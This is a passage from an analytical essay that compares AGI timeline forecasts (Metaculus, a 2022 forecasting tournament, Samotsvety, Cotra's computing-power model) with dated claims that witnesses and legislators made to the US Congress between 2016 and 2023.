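The figures nearest to December 2023 are those from mid-2023. The stricter median was 2031 then and again in December 2024, so 2031 is a reasonable comparison for claims made at the end of 2023, although the forecast may have moved in between.

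The sharpest fall came in April 2022, when the median forecast for weakly general AI moved about ten years earlier in under two weeks. *Mantic Monday 4/18/22*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, linked the change to three announcements: the image generator DALL-E 2, Google's language model PaLM, and Chinchilla, a paper and model suggesting that developers had been training AI inefficiently. But the post questioned whether these justified halving the expected wait, since four or five developments in the previous decade had seemed as exciting.

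It also offered a less flattering explanation, that the forecasters may have been following one another's alarm. Many of Metaculus's AI forecasters read LessWrong, a forum much concerned with the dangers of AI, where Eliezer Yudkowsky had just announced that he expected AI to kill everyone, probably fairly soon. Basil Halperin noted under Leong's 2022 post that the number of forecasters had risen from 284 to 354 in a month. If the newcomers expected AGI sooner than the existing forecasters did, the median could have fallen without anyone changing their mind.

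Panic or newcomers may explain some of the speed of the fall, but the median did not return to a later date. By July it was another three years earlier. Hadshar reports that a team in a forecasting tournament that year attributed the continued movement to a series of surprising systems, including Gato, a single model that could do many different kinds of task.

ChatGPT had little immediate effect on the Metaculus forecasts. The median for weakly general AI moved from 2028 at the end of October 2022 to October 2027 nine days after ChatGPT's release. Both this median and the stricter one had fallen again by March 2023. Most of the change still came before ChatGPT, including about 17 of the 26 years by which the stricter median fell between early 2022 and mid-2023. AI researchers surveyed in summer 2022 still gave a median of 2060, so Metaculus forecasters changed their minds at least several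 months before the researchers did.

Such a fall will not necessarily continue. In March 2023 a commenter under Leong's post fitted a straight line to the stricter forecasts, which showed the predicted date moving 5.5 years earlier every year. Extending that line gave October 2025 as the date for AGI, and a line fitted only to forecasts from 2022 onwards gave 31 October 2023. Both dates have passed and the question is still open, with a median forecast of April 2030 in late 2026.

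Forecasters also struggled to predict how AGI forecasts would change. In Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020), users predicted when the platform's best forecasters would, in July 2022, expect AGI to arrive. When the question closed in April 2022, the users' median answer was May 2035, and the middle half of their distribution ran from May 2031 to October 2040. The date the best forecasters actually gave was June 2030.

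### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for four months in 2022. It recruited 89 experts on AI and other risks and 80 superforecasters, people who had forecast shorter-range questions accurately. Participants worked in teams, explained their forecasts in writing and could revise them until 31 October, a month before ChatGPT was released.

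For distant questions, the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. One question asked for the date of "advanced AI", defined by Barnett's tests, except that the game Montezuma's Revenge replaced the robotics test. Another asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. In a survey after the tournament, participants also estimated the chance of AGI by 2070, defined as AI that could cheaply and fully replace human labour, or that transformed the world as profoundly as such a replacement would.

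| Median forecast | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date of advanced AI (90% range) | 2060 (2035–2120) | 2046 (2029–2097) | 2046 (2029–2100) |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| AGI by 2070 (later survey) | 13% | 25% | 20% |

The superforecasters' date for advanced AI was 20 years later than Metaculus's date for the stricter question on the same day, even though advanced AI was the easier target. The superforecasters also moved closer together as they debated, while the AI experts moved further apart. Only nine AI experts answered the question about advanced AI, and only five answered the one about Bostrom.

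The superforecasters' answers are hard to reconcile. About 26% of them gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2070, yet about 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years, nearly the same period. Their median forecast gave advanced AI a 50% chance by 2060 but AGI only a 13% chance by 2070. They may have thought that a machine could pass the four tests and still be far from replacing human workers. 80,000 Hours adds that the computing power used for training has already exceeded some of their predictions.

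### Samotsvety

Samotsvety is a small forecasting group whose members did well on public forecasting sites. In September 2022, 11 of them gave a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years and a 73% chance by 2100 (Samotsvety, 2022). Individual answers to the 20-year question ranged from 10% to 70%. They used nearly the same economic definition of AGI as the tournament's later survey.

Four months later, eight members gave much earlier dates. On average they put the chance of AGI at 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100, according to Samotsvety (2023). 80,000 Hours gives the 2030 figure as about 28%. The members' median years ranged from 2034 to 2060 and averaged 2041.

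The group said it had spent more time thinking about the question and using the latest AI systems. However, it had also changed its definition of AGI to a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a person more knowledgeable than 95% of the population, with experts on hand to help. Such a system might arrive well before AI could replace human labour, so the new definition may account for some of the shift from a 32% chance of AGI by 2042 to a 31% chance by 2030.

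### Cotra's estimate from computing power

In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to forecast transformative AI by calculation instead of by asking people for a date. She defined transformative AI as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She first estimated how much computation developers would need to train such a system, using "biological anchors" such as the computing capacity of the human brain or all the computation in animal brains over evolutionary history. She weighted the anchors by plausibility, then forecast how much computation developers could afford each year, given their spending, the price of chips and improvements in algorithms.

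In a simplified version with steady growth, the wait is

years = log(computation needed / computation available) / log(yearly growth factor)

In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra recalled that her 2020 model gave about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. By 2022, her own estimates were 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. She attributed the change mainly to a lower bar for what AI would need to do to be transformative. She now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, because AI could then speed up its own development. Her revision was therefore only partly a response to faster progress.

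The original model's weak point was its forecast of growth in effective computation. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 look back on Astral Codex Ten, reports that Cotra expected effective computation to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Her forecasts of spending and chip prices were fairly close. Her main error was on algorithms, which she assumed would improve by 30% a year but which improved by about 200%. In the simplified formula, closing a trillion-fold gap takes about 22 years at the growth she expected and about 12 at the actual rate.

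Cotra had warned that she spent the least time on algorithmic progress, and her main source for it was a single paper on image recognition. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, objected that the model's range of dates was too narrow because it treated such uncertain inputs as single values. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those forecasters commonly give in 2026. Whether its median was too late depends on when transformative AI arrives, but the model's error about growth can already be measured.

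Other models produced very different results. In its review of timeline forecasts, the research group Epoch AI compared Cotra's model with one based on general patterns in how long research goals take to achieve. The latter's median was later than 2100.

### How far to trust these forecasts

By mid-2023, forecasts for roughly comparable events ranged from 2031 on Metaculus to 2060 among the superforecasters. A witness could have cited either date as informed opinion, although Hadshar's account of the tournament's AI timelines came out only on 21 July.

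80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI, and the same worry applies to Samotsvety. Samotsvety partly tested this by looking separately at five members who had not been deeply involved in effective altruism, a movement much concerned with AI risk, before joining the group. These five gave AGI a 26% chance within 20 years, compared with 32% for the whole group, but they gave it a slightly higher chance by 2100 than the whole group did. Involvement in the movement therefore made little difference, though the sample was very small and all five had chosen to join the group and answer.

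Eli Lifland, one of Samotsvety's founders, argued that Metaculus's incentives encourage people to make shallow forecasts on many questions, and that probably fewer than 20% of its AI forecasters had done work equivalent to reading one long report on AI risk. He ranked his own group's forecasts well above the platform's. A defender of the group, replying under *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts*, pointed out that Lifland alone was about as accurate on Metaculus as the community's combined forecast. But Samotsvety acknowledges that its record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolve within 12 months. Skill at those may not carry over to questions about the next 20 or 50 years.

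Distant questions also give forecasters little reason to be careful. Barnett's question closes in December 2199, and someone who gives 2060 as the date for AGI may wait decades to learn their score. Metaculus scores forecasts and tracks users' performance, which The Decoder says motivates them to revisit their predictions, but this works best when results come soon. Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters sooner, but it rewards them for matching other forecasters' opinions, so they still score well if the whole group is wrong.

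Critics disagree about whether the criteria are too hard or too easy. 80,000 Hours says they are both, since Barnett's robotics test could delay a positive answer until long after AI can do most remote work, yet a system could pass all four tests without being able to carry out long projects or produce new scientific ideas. Ryan Carey, commenting on Leong's 2022 post, called the weakly general question's tests nearly solved but insufficient for automating all human work. Traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that the stricter question would resolve positively for something short of AGI, though only seven people traded.

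Samotsvety's Turing test has the same problem. A commenter on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* observed that judges might still be able to identify an AI long after it had transformed the economy, or that an AI might pass but cost too much to replace anyone. The group had told its members to follow the spirit of the definition rather than its exact wording, which avoids edge cases but makes it less clear what they were forecasting.

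Leong defended the Metaculus criteria by arguing that a forecasting question needs objective tests, and that any AI able to pass them would have immense implications. That is a good reason to use the questions, but not to treat their dates as dates for AGI in every sense. A witness who said in 2023 that machines would not replace most workers before 2040 could also have agreed with Metaculus's forecast of 2031.

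## Claims made to the US Congress, 2016 to 2022

On 12 October 2016, seven weeks before the Senate held its first hearing on AI, the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. It counts as a claim made to Congress because both legislators and witnesses used it. The Senate Commerce Committee's hearing notice, *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016), describes the report and its recommendations, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI cited it in his written statement.

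### The White House report

The National Science and Technology Council, which wrote the report, defined General AI as "a notional future AI system" that would behave at least as intelligently as a person in every kind of cognitive task. It saw a "broad chasm" between General AI and the narrow AI of 2016, and wrote that decades of attempts to cross it by extending narrow systems had made little headway. The council agreed with what it described as the consensus of private-sector experts, that General AI would not arrive "for at least decades".

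The public's submissions to the White House give some idea of what that consensus was based on. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, reprints a selection in its digest *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. Stephen Smith, writing for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligent AI. Sven Koenig, writing for another scientific society's AI group, said that it was decades away and might never come. Both men represented researchers in general, not the private sector, and both were writing about machines that surpass people, which are harder to build than machines that match them. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, was closer to the council's subject when he wrote that true AGI was unlikely "in the near-term".

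The council also quoted a survey in which half the respondents thought General AI at least 50% likely by 2040. This is Müller and Bostrom's median. The date was then 24 years away, which fits "at least decades" well enough but is hard to reconcile with the letter at the front of the report, which called human-level AI very unlikely within 20 years, or by 2036. A straight line from the survey's 10% year, 2022, to its 50% year, 2040, gives a probability of just over 40% by 2036. Using the most cited authors' later median, 2050, still gives 30%.

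Some gap is reasonable because the council's definition covered all cognitive tasks, while the survey asked about most jobs, and the council warned that the survey's predictions were highly uncertain. But a legislator who read only the letter would not have learned that a survey quoted in the same report implied a chance of roughly one in three.

President Obama was less definite in an interview with *Wired* that autumn. He spoke of general intelligence coming over "three decades, five decades, whatever the latest estimates are", and added "if ever", because some people argued that the problem was harder than it looked. The remark doesn't count as a claim here because he wasn't addressing Congress, but a government witness told the House much the same thing in 2018.

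The council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". Its argument rested partly on the date, but also on the view that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified: address the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems and fund research on longer-term capabilities. This reasoning holds if the medium term ends well before General AI arrives. If General AI had a real chance of arriving within 10 or 15 years, a government that took the fears seriously would behave differently from one that did not, because it would have to start at once on any safeguard that takes that long to build.

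The council had also asked researchers what would show that General AI was getting close. Some expected narrow systems to broaden gradually, until a single robot could do all the routine cleaning in a house as well as a person. Others would look for one method that could do the work of several existing ones. The obstacle researchers named most often was transfer learning, which means applying what a system has learned in one area to another. These signs were arguably more useful to a legislature than the date, because someone could check them every year.

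### Hibbard's objection

Three days before the Senate hearing, Bill Hibbard, who had written a book about superintelligent machines in 2002, objected that a White House report had underestimated the impact of AI. According to the report, many people compared AI's promise to advances in mobile computing. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) thought the right comparison was the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain.

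Hibbard reasoned that because the mind has a physical basis, technology will inevitably produce brains as good as human ones, and then better ones. He argued that human brains are all roughly equal in intelligence, but manufactured brains would vary as much as buildings and ships do in size. People who could afford a bigger brain would use it to grow richer and then buy one bigger still. Eventually, the most intelligent brains would discuss policy in languages that ordinary humans couldn't follow, and ordinary humans would have no part in the decisions. Hibbard suspected that all this had been knowingly understated in the report to avoid alarming the public.

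Hibbard gave no date, so he did not contradict "at least decades". His argument from the physical basis of the mind is a reason to think AGI is possible, but it is not evidence about whether it will take 20 years or 200. He did contradict the council on policy. He wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system, and he thought the report's recommendations on transparency were weak because it underestimated AI's impact. He admitted that disclosure might help people who wanted to build harmful systems, and proposed that the government watch for powerful AI as it does for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Few governments would set up such a scheme for the AI of 2016 alone, so his proposal is a counterexample to the council's claim that the right policies hardly depended on whether the long-term fears were justified.

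### The Senate hearing of November 2016

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas chaired the hearing on 30 November and called four witnesses: Brockman; Eric Horvitz, who ran Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond; Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University; and Steve Chien of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Most of the discussion concerned research funding, foreign competition and the shortage of trained people, according to *Senate Committee Examines the “Dawn of Artificial Intelligence”* (2016), which the Computing Research Association published the same day.

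Cruz raised the question of timing as a joke. Route Fifty, a news site for state and local officials, quotes him asking how concerned people should be about AI, or "does anyone know when Skynet goes online?", a reference to the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Horvitz replied that there was a lot of exaggeration about AI, especially in Hollywood, and that Skynet's abilities were nowhere near possible with current technology. In that 2016 answer, he did not estimate when they might become possible.

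The field's history gave Horvitz a reason to avoid dates. In his written statement, *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2016) reminded the senators that the field's founders had proposed in 1955 to make a significant advance with a small group of scientists working together for one summer. He wrote that progress had been slower than they expected but had never stopped.

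Moore was more hopeful in his written testimony than at the hearing, where he compared existing systems to "idiot savants" that could search only the space people set for them. In *Testimony Submitted to the U.S. Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation* (2016), he described deep learning as creating "the potential for advancing beyond narrow AI" to general AI, which he defined as a platform for a wide range of complex tasks. But he also wrote that AI systems might always have limitations. None of this rules out any date, so neither Moore nor Horvitz made a timeline claim in the sense used here. CRA reported that the panel agreed that AI posed no imminent threat, but that people should start thinking about the dangers anyway.

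Only Brockman gave a number, saying that general AI could be "ten to a hundred years away", according to The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness*. He also said that it was more important to work on questions people could already answer, because the answers would help with longer-term ones such as the loss of jobs. The accounts by CRA and Route Fifty omit the range, so the wording here comes from The Register alone.

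Brockman gave no date for AGI in his written evidence, *Statement of Greg Brockman*. He warned that "advanced AI has seemed just around the corner for decades" and asked the government to monitor the field and forecast its progress. He illustrated the value of measurement with the self-driving car races run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In 2004 the best car drove seven miles of a 150-mile desert course, and three years later six of eleven teams finished a course laid out like a city.

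It is not entirely clear what event Brockman's range of ten to a hundred years referred to. His written statement describes general AI systems as ones that can solve many tasks and improvise when they run into trouble, and adds that "we're moving from an era of narrow AI systems to general ones". If that move had already begun, a minimum of ten years seems long. He probably meant something closer to human-level AI when he answered the senators, but his 2016 statement does not include OpenAI's definition of AGI, which he gave the House in 2018.

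### Ten to a hundred years as a forecast

Comparing the range with a survey means supplying the probabilities that Brockman left out. Suppose that he was certain AGI would arrive between 10 and 100 years after the hearing, and that he thought each proportional step equally likely. Then every doubling of the wait carries the same probability, whether it is from 10 years to 20 or from 40 to 80. The chance that AGI has arrived within t years is

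F(t) = log₁₀(t) − 1

The periods from 10 to 20 years, 20 to 40 years and 40 to 80 years each have a probability of about 30%, and the period from 80 to 100 years has the remaining 10%. The cumulative probability F(t) reaches 50% at 10^1.5, or 31.6 years, which is 2048.

Suppose instead that he thought each single year equally likely. Then

F(t) = (t − 10) / 90

and the median wait is 55 years, which is 2071. The table sets both versions beside Müller and Bostrom's survey, whose figure for 20 years comes from the straight line described earlier.

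| | Chance within 20 years | 10% year | 50% year (median) | 90% year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brockman's range, equal proportional steps | 30% | 2029 | 2048 | 2096 |
| Brockman's range, equal years | 11% | 2035 | 2071 | 2107 |
| Müller and Bostrom's survey | about 40% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

Either way, the co-founder of a company set up to build advanced AI gave the Senate later dates than the survey did. Assuming equal proportional steps, the co-founder's median is 2048, eight years later than the median for the survey's whole sample and two years earlier than the median for its most cited authors. Assuming equal years, the co-founder's median is three decades later than the survey's.

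In Oren Etzioni's poll of March 2016, by contrast, only 7.5% of the AI researchers who answered expected superintelligence within 25 years. Brockman's range implies a 40% or a 17% chance of general AI by then. The comparison is loose, because Etzioni asked about a more demanding event and a share of respondents is not a probability. Still, it suggests that Brockman was well within the spread of expert opinion.

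The proportional version seems the more natural reading. People who say "ten to a hundred" usually mean that they are unsure of the order of magnitude, and someone who thought 2071 the midpoint would more likely have said "fifty years or so". The White House had just called human-level AI very unlikely within 20 years. Brockman's words fit both readings, so the senators could not tell from them whether he was contradicting the White House by putting the chance at 30% or more or less agreeing by putting it at 11%.

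He also did not say how sure he was of the range. If he meant that AGI had an 80% chance of arriving within it and a 10% chance of falling on each side, the medians stay the same, but the chance of AGI within 20 years rises to 34% or 19%. The difference matters most at the near end, where a certain range would rule out AGI before 30 November 2026 and an 80% range would leave a 10% chance of it arriving before then.

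### The House hearing of June 2018

According to the transcript in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Barbara Comstock of Virginia, who chaired the hearing on 26 June, spoke about AGI timelines before any witness had testified. She said that many people imagine AGI as robots or machines with human intelligence, and that "we are decades away from realizing such AGI systems". She did not hedge this or give a source.

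Tim Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), was the first witness to speak. He said general AI was "unlikely to be fully achieved for decades if at all". Persons was summarising an official assessment, so a legislator might have assumed that a body of research supported the claim.

Persons's claim had very little support. It came from GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in March 2018, which drew on a two-day meeting of 21 experts in July 2017, interviews and published research. The assessment's only claim about timing is that "some observers believe that general AI is unlikely to be achieved for decades". It does not identify the observers or cite a source for their belief. Elsewhere GAO credits views to "forum participants" when more than one expert at the meeting contributed to them, but it did not do so here. Persons kept the phrase "some observers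 believe" in the written statement that the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology printed. In his spoken summary to the subcommittees, he dropped the phrase and added "if at all", presenting an unattributed opinion as a finding.

Brockman testified next and said that AGI might be "in reach sooner than commonly expected". He began with the three inputs to an AI system: data, computing power and algorithms. Data was becoming less of a constraint, he said, because new systems no longer needed people to label every example with the right answer. One OpenAI system had learned by reading 7,000 books. The computing power used in the largest training runs had risen 300,000-fold since 2012, and he expected the trend to continue for another five years. He added that nearly all modern AI algorithms relied on one technique, the artificial neural network, which kept improving as developers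 ran it on faster machines.

He said it was an open question whether more computing power and modest improvements in algorithms would be enough for AGI. Given the pace of progress, he said, "we can't confidently rule it out", but he did not conclude that AGI was near. His written statement also raises the possibility that AGI would have to wait for a future breakthrough in algorithms or hardware.

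The weakest part of this argument is the step from computing power to general intelligence. Brockman's written statement listed advances in image recognition, translation and game playing that a 300,000-fold increase in computing power had produced, with dates and, for image recognition, accuracy figures. The list doesn't show how much more computing power a system would need before it could do most human work, or whether any amount would be enough. He came nearest to a measure when he said that neural networks had about as many artificial neurons as an insect has real ones, but he warned that the two numbers were not directly comparable. He claimed only that the future was uncertain, and his evidence was enough to show that, but it could not support a date and he didn't give one.

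### Lipinski's question

Daniel Lipinski of Illinois, the senior Democrat on Comstock's subcommittee, asked Brockman why his view of how quickly AGI could come differed from GAO's, and whether GAO was missing something.

Brockman replied that he did not know the report well enough to comment on it directly, but that much of the argument about AGI rested on emotion or intuition. He preferred to look at what was holding progress back. He said that training runs had grown 300,000-fold over a period in which Moore's law, the historical rate of improvement in computer chips, would have delivered a 12-fold increase. He repeated that this did not mean AGI would happen soon. He said that for the next five years, while the hardware kept improving at that rate, "we're in a fog and it's hard to make confident projections".

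Persons agreed that computing power, data and algorithms were all advancing together, but said many people in the field were "mildly skeptical" about how fast general AI would come. He said large, complex problems were easier to talk about than to solve, and that human intelligence was especially hard to imitate because nobody had properly defined or understood it. GAO's experts had also told him that AI was more about assisting people than replacing them.

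Under questioning, Persons softened his claim from "decades if at all" to "mildly skeptical", which was probably more accurate and much closer to Brockman's view. Someone who puts the chance of AGI within 20 years at 15% can say both that it is unlikely for decades and that nobody can rule it out sooner. The two witnesses may have disagreed less about the likely date than about how much attention an unlikely early date deserved. Brockman's evidence was a stronger objection to Comstock's statement, because she had ruled out an early arrival.

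The witnesses differed over what would limit progress. Persons thought the obstacle was a lack of understanding of intelligence, and Brockman thought it might be computing power. Their definitions help explain this difference. GAO defined general AI as a system with intelligence comparable to a human's, or greater, across the range of situations in which people interact. Not knowing what intelligence is looks like a serious handicap for anyone trying to build such a system. Brockman used OpenAI's economic definition. Developers do not need a theory of intelligence to test whether a machine does a job better than a person, so Persons's objection has much less force against AGI in that sense.

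Randy Weber of Texas asked what "most economically valuable work" meant in OpenAI's definition of AGI. Brockman admitted that the field had not entirely agreed on how to define AGI. He mentioned starting companies and other highly intellectual work, and then cleaning up disaster sites. His written examples were starting companies, making business deals and writing books, which a computer could attempt without a body, but cleaning up a disaster site takes a capable robot. His answer suggests that he meant to include physical work, and if such work counts, AGI could come years later than it would otherwise.

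None of the speakers mentioned a survey, although either of two recent ones with a median of 2061 would have helped. That date was 43 years away, which supports "decades" as the most likely wait. But Grace and colleagues also reported a 10% chance by 2025, only seven years after the hearing, and the AI authors Walsh surveyed gave the same chance by 2035. On those figures, Brockman was right, contrary to Comstock's suggestion, that a careful person could not rule out an early arrival. The phrase "if at all" had less support. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 4.1% of respondents thought the chance of human-level AI would never reach 50%.

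In 2016 Brockman told the Senate that general AI was at least ten years off, which meant late 2026 at the earliest. In 2018 he would not rule out the possibility that the next five years of growth in computing power would be enough. It is unclear whether he had changed his mind or had never meant the ten years as a firm minimum. The later claim is also harder to test. AGI did not arrive by 2023, but that does not prove him wrong, because he said only that it couldn't be ruled out. The "decades" claims are easier to test. If "decades" means at least 20 years, AGI before the middle of 2038 would prove Comstock wrong, and AGI before October 2036 would prove the White House wrong.

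Two members agreed with Brockman about the pace of change. Elizabeth Esty of Connecticut said that his figures made Moore's law "look puny" and that general AI was the issue she cared about most. Bill Foster of Illinois, a physicist, had used neural networks in the 1990s to classify particle collisions. He said that the algorithms had changed little since then but that the difference in computing power was "breathtaking", and he expected a huge leap forward even without new ideas. But he was talking about automation in general and did not say when AGI would arrive.

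### Evidence without dates

Fei-Fei Li, the third witness, compared AI to physics in its early days, perhaps even before Newton, and said it had a long way to go before it realised its full potential to help people. She found it hard to imagine machines replacing the whole nursing profession, even on the most optimistic assessment. These remarks suggest a long wait, but she gave no timeline. In her written answers, she said she avoided the term AGI because researchers did not agree on whether distinguishing it from AI was necessary or even made sense.

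Jaime Carbonell of Carnegie Mellon had worked in the field for more than 40 years, longer than any other witness, but he missed the hearing because of a medical emergency, so members never questioned him. His written statement gives no date for AGI. He wrote that the researchers trying to reach it directly were after "the proverbial gold at the end of the long rainbow". He expected AGI research to revive as people gradually combined better methods into larger systems, rather than through the sudden change of approach that its enthusiasts wanted. He was working on part of this himself, trying to build neural networks that change their own structure to suit a task.

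He also listed "AI is impossible" among the common myths about the field, recalling that sceptics had once said the same about champion chess programs, speech recognition and driving in traffic. He expected the claim that AGI is impossible to be harder to refute, because people would set a more difficult test each time a machine passed the last one. He said only time and much research would show whether true AGI was achievable. Persons's "if at all" had left the question equally open, but without giving a reason.

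Carbonell also called transfer learning a small but important step towards AGI. Two years earlier, it was the obstacle that researchers had mentioned most often to the White House. GAO's assessment described a neural network that had first learned to recognise ordinary images and then learned to diagnose diabetic eye disease as accurately as human specialists, using fewer medical images than it would otherwise have needed. Researchers had also told the White House to look for one method replacing several, and Brockman remarked that one technique now underlay all of AI. Neither development showed that AGI was close, but nobody at the hearing noted that both were evidence on signs that researchers had told the government to look for.

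No member asked about timing in the written questions that followed the hearing. Besides her question about research paths, Comstock asked whether attackers might misuse AGI. Neal Dunn of Florida asked whether AI could be psychopathic, compassionate or perfectly conscious, and Jacky Rosen of Nevada asked about training and bias. Foster had said at the hearing that he would ask where to find the best information on how quickly AI was coming, but his printed questions are about patent law. The four sets of replies contain no date for AGI. Brockman came closest, writing that he expected many useful insights for AGI to come from outside machine learning "in the coming years".

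### A gap from 2019 to 2022

This section has no dated claim about AGI to compare from the next four years, but several sources might contain one. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, testified to the House science committee in June 2019. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created in 2018, delivered its final report in 2021, and the Congressional Research Service briefed members on AI throughout. The earlier years are not fully covered either. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on machine learning in December 2017, recorded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Digital Decision-Making* (2019). Any of these sources could include a passing remark about AGI, so Congress may have heard claims that are missing here.

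The claims made to Congress in 2016 and 2018 came before Metaculus began forecasting AGI in January 2020. The dates predicted there became sharply earlier during 2022. When the Senate held its best-known AI hearing in May 2023, almost six years had passed since the meeting of experts behind GAO's assessment.

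## Claims made to the US Congress in 2023

Witnesses at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee's hearings on AI in May and July 2023 relied on their own judgement or on what named colleagues had said, and none gave a probability for any AGI date. Nobody at the hearings mentioned aloud the median forecast of 2059 from the latest survey of AI researchers, or Metaculus's forecast of 2031 for its stricter AGI question.

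### The Senate hearing of 16 May

Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut chaired the hearing and called three witnesses: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University and a critic of contemporary AI; and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. All three testified under oath, as is customary in the Judiciary Committee.

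Only Marcus said how many years away AGI might be, and he did so in passing. In the transcript published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Blumenthal asked about AI's effect on employment. Marcus replied that AGI would replace a large fraction of human jobs in the long run, but that "we're not that close" to it, despite the media hype. He expected AGI to affect labour profoundly when it came, and added "maybe let's say it's 50 years".

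Fifty years from the hearing is 2073, but it would be unfair to hold Marcus to that year, because "maybe let's say" sounds like someone picking a number to complete a sentence. A moment earlier he had said that nobody knew whether AI would take 10 years or 100 to reduce the total number of jobs. He was firmer in claiming that AGI was not close, and pointed out that the systems of 2023 were unreliable, could not really plan and had limited reasoning. He thought people would laugh at them in 20 years, so he expected a great deal of progress by 2043 and still placed AGI about three decades after that.

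Marcus did not define AGI, so it is unclear which survey result to compare with his figure. His estimate of 50 years, or 2073, is 14 years later than the survey's median of 2059 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. But he was talking about jobs, and the same survey's median for the automation of all occupations was 2164. His date falls between the two medians, within the range of what researchers had said. The Metaculus median, for a stricter question, was more than 40 years earlier than his date.

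Later in the hearing, Blumenthal asked how soon self-aware or self-learning AI would be usable. Marcus said he had no idea about self-awareness, because nobody really understands what it is. He said existing systems could already improve themselves modestly, but much greater self-improvement "could happen in 2 years, it could happen in 20 years", because basic methods had yet to be invented. The top of that range is ten times the bottom, as it was in the ten to a hundred years that Brockman had given the Senate for general AI in 2016. The early end of Marcus's range is also hard to reconcile with AGI being 50 years away, because AI that improves itself could speed up later progress, as Cotra had argued. No senator asked Marcus why AGI would still be half a century away if strong self-improvement might arrive by 2025.

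Altman made two remarks about timing. When Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii asked what kind of licensing scheme he had in mind, he said that the licences were meant less for the models of 2023 than for the approach to AGI, and that "this may take a long time. I'm not sure." Near the end of the hearing he asked the senators to spend time on the challenges of more capable systems, which were "maybe not super far" away. The remarks are consistent, because the second is about systems more capable than GPT-4, which need not be AGI. The first leans towards a late arrival for AGI, but he said he was unsure, and neither remark rules out any date, so they give a legislator almost nothing to plan with.

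He also told Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey that when OpenAI began in 2015, the idea that AGI was even possible was far outside respectable opinion. This was not true of the researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey, few of whom had ruled out human-level AI, though it may have been true of Silicon Valley or the press.

Altman did not define AGI when he spoke in May 2023. Two years later, he told another Senate committee that OpenAI generally meant a system able to handle "increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields". This is looser than the definition in the company's Charter, because "many fields" could be ten or a thousand, and a system can work at human level without outperforming humans.

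Montgomery did not say when AGI might come. She described AI as "just a tool" and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of it, with the strictest rules for the riskiest. The arrival date of AGI hardly matters under such a scheme. Altman's proposal did not need a date either, because he wanted licences to apply whenever a developer passed a threshold of computing power or, preferably, of capability. This may be one reason why the senators, who spent much of the hearing on licences and agencies, never pressed the witnesses on when AGI might arrive.

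Blumenthal came closest to making a timeline claim of his own. After Altman said "maybe not super far", Blumenthal said that the dangers of more capable AI "may be closer than a lot of people appreciate". In the same remark, he mentioned private conversations he had had with Altman before the hearing. He gave no number of years in May but did in July.

### Musk's forecast in the House

Representative Ro Khanna told a House Armed Services subcommittee on 18 July that Elon Musk had forecast AGI in five to six years. Five to six years from the hearing is July 2028 to July 2029, but Khanna was recalling an earlier conversation, so Musk may have meant somewhat earlier dates.

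The researchers' median date was some 30 years later than Musk's, but in their survey they also gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2029. Musk therefore expected it at a time that researchers considered an unlikely but real possibility. Samotsvety's forecast of a 31% chance by 2030 was closer to his view.

Haniyeh Mahmoudian's reply that AGI would "obviously" not come in five years was too strong. "Obviously" implies near-certainty, which neither the survey nor Samotsvety supported. A chance of just under 10% by mid-2028 would have justified "probably not". Klon Kitchen's word, "aspirational", expresses doubt without ruling AGI out and fits the survey well. Neither witness said when AGI would come.

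Alexandr Wang gave no date either and objected that AGI was ill-defined. He identified a real difficulty, since the medians of Metaculus's two AGI questions were then almost six years apart. Musk's window was later than the median for the question with easier tests and two or three years earlier than the median for the one with harder tests.

### Bengio's revision

Blumenthal's subcommittee met again on 25 July and heard from Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, the method behind modern AI; Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley; and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic. Bengio made the most definite AGI timeline claim of the three.

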